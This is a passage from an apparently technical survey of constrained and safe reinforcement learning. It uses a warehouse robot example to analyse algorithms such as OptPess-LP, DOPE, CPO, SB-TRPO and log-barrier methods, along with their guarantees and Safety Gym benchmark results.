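No algorithm can avoid violations from the first episode without prior knowledge. Suppose the robot must choose between two untried routes, one clear and one blocked, without knowing which is which. Whatever policy it starts with, it takes at least one of the routes with a probability of at least one half. If that route is the blocked one, the expected number of collisions is at least 0.5, fifty times the limit. Müller and colleagues make the more general point that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

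A known policy with a positive constraint margin changes this, because the learner can mix small amounts of exploration into it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea behind EpsMix to costs. Before each episode, the algorithm computes a pessimistic bound $U$ on the expected cost of the policy it wants to try. If $U$ is above the limit, it runs that policy with probability

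$$\frac{d - J_c(\pi_b)}{U - J_c(\pi_b)}$$

and the safe policy $\pi_b$ otherwise, which makes the pessimistic cost of the mixture exactly $d$. The robot has no data on the shortcut, so $U = 1$, and it may take the shortcut with probability $0.008/0.998$, or about once in 125 trips. At a thousand trips a day, that is eight trials a day.

As the robot collects data, $U$ falls and the permitted share rises. With Hoeffding's inequality, $\delta = 0.05$ divided among 10,000 checks, and an observed collision rate of 10% throughout, the numbers are:

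| Shortcut trips so far | Pessimistic collision rate | Permitted share of shortcut trips | Total trips by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.3% | 6,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 4.5% | 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 6.5% | 183,000 |

After six months, the robot is close to the best share of 8.2%. It has had about 1,350 collisions, fewer than the roughly 1,830 the limit would have allowed.

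### Planning with visit frequencies

With many junctions, the learner has to decide how to divide the allowed cost among them. It can solve an ordinary decision process backwards, from the last step to the first, by choosing the best action in each state separately. This doesn't work with a cost limit, because whether the robot can take a risk at one junction and stay within the limit depends on the risks it takes at all the others.

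The standard solution is to plan with visit frequencies instead of actions. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the robot is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The expected return and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{q\ge0}\;\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a') \qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h>1.$$

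The last condition requires the probability of being in each state to equal the probability of arriving there, and a similar condition fixes the starting state. The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software can find the optimum. The policy then takes action $a$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$, which includes any randomness the best policy needs. A problem with 25 grid squares, four actions and 20 steps needs 2,000 variables.

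A learner has to use estimates in this program. Efroni and colleagues use optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so the best policy is always among the candidates. But these estimates also admit policies that look safe only because there is too little data, which is why their algorithms violate the limit.

### OptPess-LP and DOPE

Liu and colleagues stay optimistic about reward but become pessimistic about cost. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a policy $\pi_b$ that is strictly within the limit, and in the basic version also its expected cost. It repeats four steps:

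1. Estimate transitions, rewards and costs from all past episodes, with an error radius $\beta$ for each state-action pair that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.
2. Add a bonus proportional to $\beta$ to each reward, and a penalty of $(1+HS)\beta$ to each cost.
3. Compute the expected cost of $\pi_b$ with these penalties. If it has not fallen below the midpoint between the true cost of $\pi_b$ and the limit, run $\pi_b$.
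4. Otherwise, use the linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a penalized cost within the limit, and run that policy.

At first, the penalties are so large that even $\pi_b$ appears to break the limit, and the algorithm runs it only because the designer vouches for its safety. Once the robot has collected enough data along $\pi_b$'s usual route to reduce the penalties there, $\pi_b$ appears to satisfy the limit with some margin, and so do policies that differ slightly from it. The robot then explores outwards from that route. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, so every policy the robot runs is actually within the limit.

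Pessimism can exclude the best policy, so the reward bonus has a second job. It must be large enough for the remaining policies to look at least as good as the excluded one, or the algorithm could settle for a mediocre policy and never collect the data that would readmit the best. The bonus therefore contains a factor of one over the Slater gap $\xi = d - J_c(\pi_b)$, and so does the resulting bound on lost reward:

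$$\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

apart from logarithms and terms that do not grow with $K$.

The penalties are very conservative. On the 25-square grid, the factor $1+HS$ is 501. With $\delta = 0.05$ and ten million planned episodes, an action that the robot has taken a million times at a given step still carries a penalty of about 2.9, although no single step can cost more than 1. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tested an implementation of OptPess-LP and found that it chose the baseline for long stretches. This is consistent with the StepMix experiments in the previous section, where OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

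Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds optimism about the transitions. Its linear program selects both a policy and, from the transition models still consistent with the data, the one that makes the policy look best. A favourable model could also understate the cost, but the pessimistic cost already includes an allowance for errors in the transitions, and Bura and colleagues prove that this allowance covers the largest possible understatement. They also use tighter confidence bounds that take variance into account. The safety guarantee is of the same kind, and the bound on lost reward improves by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

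For the grid, with a Slater gap of 1 and a return of up to 20, the bounds give the following orders of magnitude. They leave out constants and logarithms, and they describe the worst case:

| Algorithm | Episodes on the baseline first | Episodes until the average loss is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | 10 billion | 4 trillion |
| DOPE | 400 million | 160 billion |
| Best algorithm without a cost limit | none | 800,000 |

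No warehouse could wait that long, so the proofs show that zero violation is compatible with eventually finding the best policy, but not that it is practical. The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a wireless station sent video to a device and tried to keep the device's buffer from emptying, but could use its fast service for at most half of the ten steps on average. The baseline used only a fifth of the permitted amount. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, while the optimistic algorithm of Efroni and colleagues exceeded it by a large total amount. DOPE left the baseline and began to approach the best policy while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate. But the problem has only 21 states and two actions, and Bura and colleagues computed the baseline from the true model, which a real designer would not have.

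### What the Slater gap buys

The factor of $1/\xi$ has a simple origin. An algorithm with imperfect estimates must stay some distance $\varepsilon$ below the limit. One way to do so is to replace the best policy with the safe one on a fraction $\varepsilon/\xi$ of episodes, since each replacement lowers the expected cost by $\xi$ if the best policy is exactly at the limit. The expected loss of reward is then

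$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}\,\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_b)\big).$$

For the robot, $\xi$ is 0.008, so staying 0.001 below the limit gives up one eighth of what the shortcut adds. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has a term of the same form in its regret bound for policies that must satisfy the limit strictly.

Halving the gap $\xi$ doubles the proved bound on loss over a fixed number of episodes. For small gaps, it also quadruples the time spent on the baseline, which is proportional to $1/\xi^2$. If the gap is zero, the safe policy uses the whole limit and leaves no room to try anything that might cost more. StepMix avoids the gap factor in the main term of its loss bound, but only in the special case where the cost is lost reward.

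The most cautious baseline is not necessarily the best one. In experiments by Bura and colleagues, less cautious baselines led to somewhat lower losses, although the bound would suggest the opposite. A cautious baseline leaves more room to explore, but it usually collects less reward while the robot is running it.

The gap also matters for Lagrangian methods, because it limits how high the price ever needs to go. The right price $\lambda^*$ satisfies

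$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_b)}{\xi},$$

which gives 1.122 for the robot. Both Müller and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues use the gap to set a ceiling on the price. A designer who assumes too large a gap may set the ceiling too low, and then no permitted price is high enough to enforce the limit.

The gap need not affect the bound on violations. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) studies a learner that chooses among a fixed set of controllers. Its bound on lost reward contains the inverse gap, so it grows as the gap shrinks, but its bound on cumulative violation does not.

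The designer may have a safe policy without knowing its margin $\xi$. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* runs the policy until there is enough data for a conservative estimate of the margin. With a single limit, $T$ planned trips and a cost of at most 1 per trip, this takes at most about $8\ln(4T/\delta)/\xi^2$ trips. For the robot, with $\xi = 0.008$, $\delta = 0.05$ and ten million planned trips, that is about 2.6 million trips, or seven years. The bound doesn't account for how rare collisions are. An inequality that did would reduce the number of trips, but verifying a small margin would still be slow.

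### When no safe policy is known

If a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown, the learner has to search for one and may break the limit while doing so. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for designers who know only that a policy with a certain margin exists. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and a shrinking safety margin to keep the signed sum of violations below a constant for any number of episodes. The constant is of order $H^5S^3A/\xi^2$, which is 200 billion on the grid with a gap of 1. Since an episode costs at most 20, the bound would permit ten billion episodes at the highest possible cost, and more if later safe episodes cancel some of the violations.

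*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, gives a stronger guarantee by separating the search for policies that meet the cost limits from the steps that follow. There are several rewards, such as speed and low energy use, and a user states how much each one matters. The search ignores these rewards. One part of the algorithm puts more weight on whichever limit recent policies have broken most, and another looks for policies that reduce the weighted cost. The search stops when the total cost observed so far is far enough below what each limit allows to rule out luck.

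The algorithm then builds a safe policy that picks one of the policies from the search at random before each episode. Many of those policies may have been unsafe, but the expected cost of a random pick is the average of their costs, and the stopping rule ensures that this average is strictly within the limits. The construction works because costs below the limits offset costs above them, which is also why the signed sum is a poor measure of safety during learning. The algorithm then explores as before, using the new policy in place of a known safe policy, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every later policy is within the limits.

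The length of the search is of order

$$\frac{H^4S^2A + nH^2}{\varrho^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of limits and $\varrho$ is the largest margin that any policy can achieve on all of them at once. For the grid with $\varrho = 1$, this is about 400 million episodes, each of which may be unsafe. The bound depends on the safest policy available, so a designer can shorten the search by giving the agent a very safe option, such as staying at the dock. But if the designer knows in advance that this option is safe, the robot can start from it and skip the unsafe phase altogether.

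Later exploration also takes more episodes than in the single-reward algorithms. The bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, but it contains the square of the ratio of episode length to margin. The bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE contain only the first power of the inverse margin. Halving the margin can therefore require sixteen times as many episodes for the same accuracy. A variant of the algorithm is useful when priorities may change. It explores once, before any preference among the rewards is specified, and can then compute a safe policy for any preference without sending the robot out again.

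## Limiting the size of each policy update, and what benchmarks show

The algorithms in the previous section keep separate estimates for every state and action. This works on a grid of 25 squares but not for a warehouse robot that steers by laser distance readings. Such a robot's policy is usually a neural network, and changing the network's weights can alter the robot's behaviour in every state at once. Researchers therefore limit how much each update can change the policy. If the new policy acts almost like the old one, its return and cost should be almost the same.

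### From small mixtures to trust regions

Sham Kakade and John Langford turned this idea into a theorem in 2002. Their method, conservative policy iteration, computes a policy $\pi'$ that looks better than the current policy $\pi$ and mixes the two. At each step, the agent follows $\pi'$ with a small probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. Data from $\pi$ give a good estimate of how much a single departure from $\pi$ changes the expected return. The estimate can go wrong when the agent departs more than once, because the first departure may lead to states that $\pi$ seldom visits. Two departures have a probability of order $\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ halves the expected gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter. With a small enough $\alpha$, the gain exceeds the error.

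Mixtures are awkward with neural networks because the agent has to store every policy that entered the mixture. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, updates a single network instead. It limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities to a small number $\delta$. (In this section, $\delta$ is this limit, not a failure probability.) The policies within this limit form the trust region. The KL divergence is zero when two policies agree and grows as they differ. For example, if a policy picks a steering angle at random around some mean, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ lets the mean move by about 1.4 degrees per update.

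The KL divergence is infinite if the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never took. A limit on the divergence therefore prevents a robot that never uses the shortcut between the racks from ever starting to, as SPIBB does. This seldom comes up in experiments because neural network policies usually start with some probability of taking every action, which also means that the first policy already takes risks.

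### Bounding the cost of the next policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended trust regions to problems with cost limits. Their method, CPO, rests on an identity from Kakade and Langford's work:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The distribution $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often $\pi'$ visits each state, with later visits discounted.

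The agent has data from $\pi$ but none from $\pi'$, so CPO averages over $d^{\pi}$ instead. The error depends partly on how much the two distributions differ:

$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big],$$

where $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one changed action can affect every state that follows. The error also depends on how much a state can matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest size, in any state, of the average advantage of the actions that $\pi'$ chooses. Since $D_{TV}$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, any policy in the trust region satisfies

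$$J_c(\pi') \;\le\; J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big] + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

CPO chooses $\pi'$ so that the first two terms on the right add up to at most the limit $d$. The last term is then the largest possible violation.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, ran CPO with a software library's default settings, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the last term is

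$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a whole episode cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The theorem's bound on the violation is therefore 14 times the highest cost any policy could incur, so it guarantees nothing. With the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound falls below the highest possible cost only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.88, which corresponds to looking about eight steps ahead.

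A smaller trust region would make the bound meaningful, but the policy would change very slowly. To limit the violation to 1, $\delta$ has to be about $5\times10^{-9}$. The mean steering angle could then move by about a thousandth of a degree per update, or one degree in a thousand updates, the number Wagner and colleagues used for a whole training run.

Achiam and colleagues describe a version of the update that includes the error term in the constraint. If the starting policy is feasible, this version keeps every later policy within the limit and never lowers the return. They expected its steps to be too small, so CPO leaves the term out and relies on the trust region. They state that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", but this describes the version they did not run. In the abstract they claim only "near-constraint satisfaction", but at the usual settings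 the theorem doesn't support that either.

The bound describes the worst environment, so its large value doesn't mean that violations of this size occur. In most environments, small changes to the policy have small effects. However, the trust region has a weakness that could matter in practice. It limits only the *average* divergence, so the policy can change completely in rarely visited states. A state that accounts for one visit in a thousand could have a divergence of 10 without pushing the average above its limit of 0.01. That is enough to make the robot always take an action that it previously took once in 22,000 visits. If the rare state is a person stepping out of the gap, the average is of little use for predicting what the robot will do.

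### One update, step by step

Near the current weights, CPO treats reward and cost as linear. If $x$ is the change in the weights, it solves

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c = J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the policy's behaviour. An update has four steps:

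1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$.
2. If some $x$ meets both conditions, propose the one with the highest predicted reward.
3. If none does, propose a recovery step, the change within the trust region that reduces cost the most, whatever it does to the reward:
$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$
4. Shrink the proposed step until it passes a check against the batch without the linear approximation.

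Suppose the network has two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g = (10, 0)$ and $b = (30, -40)$, and the cost limit is 25. The longest step allowed is $\sqrt{2\delta} \approx 0.141$, which can lower the cost by at most 7.1.

| Cost before the update | What CPO does | Predicted cost after | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | takes the best step for reward | 24.2 | +1.41 |
| 25 | moves along the limit | 25.0 | +1.13 |
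| 35 | takes a recovery step | 27.9 | −0.85 |
| 27.9 | returns to the limit | 25.0 | +0.68 |

A policy with a cost of 35 needs two updates to get back to the limit, and until then the agent collects data with policies that violate it.

The second step also calculates how much weight to give cost. Unlike a Lagrangian method, CPO calculates this weight from scratch at each update, using the current estimates, which avoids the swings described in the previous section.

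### Errors in the estimates

The bound assumes exact values for the current policy's cost and advantages, but CPO estimates them from a batch and leaves no margin for error. When more risk brings more reward, CPO moves the policy up to the cost limit, so even a small estimation error can push the true cost over it.

Suppose the warehouse robot is exactly at its limit of 0.01 collisions per trip and updates its policy after every thousand trips. A batch contains ten collisions on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If one batch contains seven, the limit appears to CPO to allow three more collisions per thousand trips. The robot then uses the shortcut more often, and the true rate rises to about 0.013. The check in the fourth step cannot detect the mistake because it uses the same batch. The next batch will probably reveal it, which is the practical benefit of small steps.

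OptPess-LP and DOPE, from the previous section, allow for such errors by adding a penalty to the estimated cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) takes a similarly cautious approach, with an algorithm that changes the policy only when it can guarantee an improvement with enough confidence. On a task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the algorithm learned steadily but more slowly than an ordinary method, and with little data it made no updates.

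Achiam and colleagues add a different kind of safety margin by training a model to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and adding this probability to the cost. In their experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO stayed close to the limit even without the added term, which removed almost all of the remaining violations. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, for example, the cost jumped when the robot learned to run, because the weight on the cost could not rise fast enough.

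### Later methods

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces C-TRPO, which changes the shape of the trust region by adding a barrier term to the KL divergence. Policies close to the cost limit then count as far away, so the trust region contains only feasible policies. C-TRPO still has to estimate the cost, and errors in the estimate can put a policy over the limit. When that happens, according to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that minimizes cost within an ordinary trust region.

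Wagner and colleagues show that recovery steps can leave an agent permanently too cautious. In a warehouse version of their example, the robot first decides whether to enter the gap and then whether to drive through it fast or slowly. Only fast driving causes collisions, and only a slow trip through the gap earns a reward, so the best safe policy is to enter and drive slowly. But staying out of the gap also reduces collisions, so with a cost limit of zero, no CPO update ever makes the robot more likely to enter. If the first policy enters on 10% of trips, the robot will never earn more than 10% of what the best safe policy earns.

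Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The rest of the permitted change can go towards reward. They prove that, with exact updates in a finite problem, the cost falls to the lowest possible level and the return approaches the best achievable at that cost. The theorem describes the end result of learning, and they explicitly leave safety during training out of scope. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment.

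*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also improves safety gradually instead of forcing the policy back within the limit at once. It first calculates a target policy closer to the feasible set, then trains the network to imitate it. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of carefully tuned alternatives, with more stable learning early in training, when the policy has little information about where the limits lie. It also proves that the method converges to the safe set, but the agent may still run unsafe policies before it converges.

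### Safety Gym

For several years, researchers tested their methods on different tasks and measured safety in different ways. In 2019, Ray and colleagues introduced a common benchmark called Safety Gym. It has 18 simulated environments with safety constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a car, a four-legged robot called Doggo and a simple point that can turn and move. They have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot rely on memorizing a safe route.

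In the experiments, each step with an unsafe interaction costs 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, so a "safe" policy may spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. The benchmark has three metrics:

- the average return per episode;
- the average cost per episode, which shows whether the current policy is within the limit;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost since the start of training divided by the number of steps.

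Only the cost rate measures safety throughout training. At the cost limit, this rate is 0.025, so the Point and Car robots, which trained for ten million steps, could meet the target with 250,000 unsafe steps. Like the signed sum in the previous section, the cost rate lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a good cost rate can conceal large swings in cost, but prefer the measure because it counts every unsafe step.

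They compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods and two methods that ignore cost, TRPO and PPO (a simpler relative of TRPO). The table shows averages over all 18 environments as a percentage of PPO's result:

| Method | Return at the end | Excess over the limit at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 109% | 113% | 100% |
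| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 33% | 2% | 27% |

After training, CPO exceeded the limit by more than half as much as an agent that ignored safety. The Lagrangian methods ended close to the limit, but during training they still took unsafe steps about a quarter as often as PPO. Their returns were also low. On the Doggo environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO had an average return of zero, so it was safe mainly because it made no progress on the tasks. CPO exceeded the limit there by slightly more than PPO did.

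These results contradict the CPO paper, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation errors in harder environments. They also left out the learned danger prediction, but that is unlikely to fully explain the difference, since CPO did well without it in the earlier tests. They used only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods.

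*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, lists CPO as having a worst-case guarantee on cost and the Lagrangian version of TRPO as having none. Yet on Safety Gym, Lagrangian TRPO came much closer to the cost limit than CPO did. This is possible because CPO's guarantee is so weak.

### Newer measurements

Safety Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, maintains and extends the original benchmark. Wagner and colleagues used it to compare SB-TRPO with ten earlier methods, on five navigation tasks and two tasks with a speed limit. They set the cost limit to zero for all ten, because no number of collisions is acceptable when each one is a catastrophe. Besides average return and cost, they report the share of episodes without any violation. All figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, averaged over five runs. The table shows two of the tasks,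 driving a car in a circle without leaving a marked area and steering the Point robot to a goal between hazards:

| Method | Circle: return | Circle: cost | Circle: episodes without violation | Goal: return | Goal: cost | Goal: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
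| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 3.9 | 97% | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

No method achieved an average cost of zero on the navigation tasks. In 17 of the 50 pairings of an earlier method with a navigation task, the average cost exceeded even the old limit of 25, although the target was zero. On the Point robot's goal task, SB-TRPO achieved a fairly high return but had a violation in about one episode in three. On the speed-limit tasks, several methods had almost no violations.

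CPO looks much safer here than in Safety Gym, probably because of the different limit. With a limit of zero, almost any violation triggers CPO's recovery step, so it can spend most of its training reducing cost. Wagner and colleagues found that the updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly perpendicular to the direction that would improve reward, or pointed away from it. On four of the five navigation tasks, both methods ended with negative returns, so their robots were often safe because they avoided the task. The zero limit is a particular problem for C-TRPO because its barrier needs some distance between the policy's cost and the limit.

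When the limit was 15 instead of zero, both methods learned to drive in a circle, but the share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 54% for CPO and from 97% to 69% for C-TRPO. On a swimming task with a speed limit, that share fell from at least 97% to less than 1% for both. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a looser limit makes the easier tasks less safe without much gain in reward. Their conclusion holds for the two Lagrangian methods they tested, but not for CPO and C-TRPO on the circle task. CPO's average return there rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, counting only the returns from episodes without a violation.

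Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, kept the limit at 25 and still found frequent violations. FOCOPS and PCPO, two successors of CPO, earned high returns on two running tasks but struggled to find a policy within the limit. PCPO also failed to find one on navigation tasks, as did IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier. Their own method, IP3O, gives the agent a small reward for staying below the limit and a penalty that increases smoothly above it. IP3O stayed within the limit on the running tasks, but it too often exceeded the limit on the navigation tasks when its safety parameter was set lower.

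On the circle task, Wagner and colleagues saw policies with almost no violations become temporarily unsafe again during training, because SB-TRPO does not consider how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. An evaluation of only the final policy would miss these periods.

The methods in these comparisons are "on-policy", meaning they learn from fresh data and discard it after each update. As Ray and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps neither old data nor a model of its environment must keep having accidents to learn to avoid them. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) defends the continued use of on-policy methods for research because they are easy to analyse and provide strong baselines, even though they need a lot of data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during both training and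 use.

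## Barrier methods that keep every trained policy within the limits

CPO lets a policy move right up to its cost limit, where a small estimation error is enough to push it over. Barrier methods change the objective so that its best point always lies some distance inside the limit. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, let $m_i(\theta) = d_i - J_{c_i}(\theta)$ be the constraint margin for limit $i$. The log-barrier objective and its gradient are

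$$B_\eta(\theta) = J(\theta) + \eta\sum_i \log m_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla B_\eta(\theta) = \nabla J(\theta) + \eta\sum_i \frac{\nabla m_i(\theta)}{m_i(\theta)}.$$

Here $\eta > 0$ is the weight of the barrier, although it stood for a step size in an earlier section. While a margin is large, its logarithm changes slowly and the reward dominates. As the margin nears zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The last term of the gradient has the margin in its denominator, so it grows as the margin shrinks and pushes the policy back from the limit.

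Suppose the warehouse robot's policy has a single parameter $q$, the share of trips on which it takes the shortcut. With the collision rates used for cost limits above, its return is $0.70 + 0.11q$ and its margin is $m = 0.008 - 0.098q$. The slope of the barrier objective is then $0.11 - 0.098\,\eta/m$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the slope is about 0.098 when the robot never takes the shortcut and −0.87 when the margin is 0.0001. The slope is zero at a margin of about 0.0009, where the robot takes the shortcut on 7.3% of trips instead of the permitted 8.2% and earns 0.001 less than the best policy within the limit. A smaller $\eta$ would reduce this loss but bring the policy closer to the limit.

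### Why the step must shrink

The barrier alone does not keep the robot safe, because learning changes the policy in discrete steps. Starting from $q=0$ with a step size of 1, a single update would raise $q$ to 0.098 and the collision rate to 0.0116, which is over the limit. The policy would skip the region where the barrier is steep and land where the margin is negative and its logarithm is undefined. Close to the limit, at a margin of 0.0001, the same step size would lower $q$ by 0.87, far more than its current value of about 0.08.

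Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recalculate the step at every update. Suppose the margin changes at rate $\beta$ in the direction of the step, and a smoothness constant $M$ limits how quickly that rate can itself change. Then a step of length at most

$$\frac{m}{2|\beta| + \sqrt{M m}}$$

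uses no more than half of the margin. For the robot $M$ is zero, and the formula gives exactly half. With several limits, the shortest permitted step applies. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, also shortens the step where the barrier curves sharply, so that the policy does not overshoot the best point.

A margin that loses at most half its size in each update never reaches zero. But the robot has to measure the margin, and this becomes harder as the margin shrinks. The table shows what happens if the robot uses exactly half each time, and how many trips it needs to measure each margin with a standard error of one quarter of its size:

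| Share of shortcut trips | Collision rate | Margin | Trips needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 500 |
| 4.1% | 0.006 | 0.004 | 6,000 |
| 6.1% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 32,000 |
| 7.1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 143,000 |

LB-SGD accounts for the remaining error by using a lower confidence bound on the margin and an upper bound on $|\beta|$ in the step formula.

### What the proofs assume and what they cost

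The safety proof needs a starting policy with a positive margin on every limit, such as the robot's established route. It also needs a valid smoothness constant, chosen in advance. If the designer sets this constant too low, a step can use more than half of the margin, and setting it too high slows learning.

The remaining assumption is that a policy close to its limits can always move away from them. There must be a direction in which all the nearly exhausted margins grow at no less than some fixed rate $\ell$, a condition that optimization theorists call an extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. Suppose the robot has one limit on collisions and another on late parcels. If both margins are small, and every change that prevents collisions makes more parcels late, no such direction exists. A problem with a single limit can also fail the condition, because the margin can level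 off near zero, so that small changes in the policy hardly affect it. Usmanova and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that such a problem meets the condition by definition.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example in which, without this assumption, the margin can shrink to the order of $e^{-1/\eta}$. For $\eta = 0.05$, that is about two billionths, which is too small to measure with any realistic amount of data.

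With the assumption, the margins stay above a constant times $\eta$, and this bound determines how much data the method needs. If the estimate of a margin $m$ is wrong by $w$, the barrier term is wrong by about $\eta w/m^2$, which is of order $w/\eta$ when $m$ is of order $\eta$. Finding a policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best requires both $\eta$ and the gradient error to be of order $\varepsilon$. The error $w$ must then be of order $\varepsilon^2$, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes per update.

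The method of Usmanova and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates, so its total is of order $\varepsilon^{-7}$. For general problems they prove only that it reaches a point where no small change would help much. Ni and Kamgarpour apply the same algorithm to constrained decision processes and prove that it approaches the best policy overall. Their total is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes. For this result they also assume that the set of possible policies is rich enough and that the policies remain sufficiently random.

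The best comparable method that Ni and Kamgarpour survey needs order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, but it keeps the violation at zero only on average over the course of learning. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the difference is a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants. They leave open whether safe exploration requires this many more samples or a better algorithm or proof would reduce the number.

The constants are worse than the exponent. Ni and Kamgarpour's bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-10-12m}$, where $m$ is now the number of limits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is $10^{22}$ for one limit and $10^{34}$ for two.

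Experiments need far less data, but they go beyond what the proofs cover. Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on Safety Gym with a policy of about 588,400 parameters. They first trained each robot to reach a large goal area, which gave them a safe starting policy, then continued training with a smaller goal. After the switch, LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit with all three robots but ended with slightly lower returns than a Lagrangian method, which exceeded the limit because it had to learn a new multiplier. Both methods estimated costs from a learned model of the environment, and the researchers acknowledge that errors in this model break the proof's assumptions. The safety claim also covers only training after the switch, so someone still has to find a safe starting policy.

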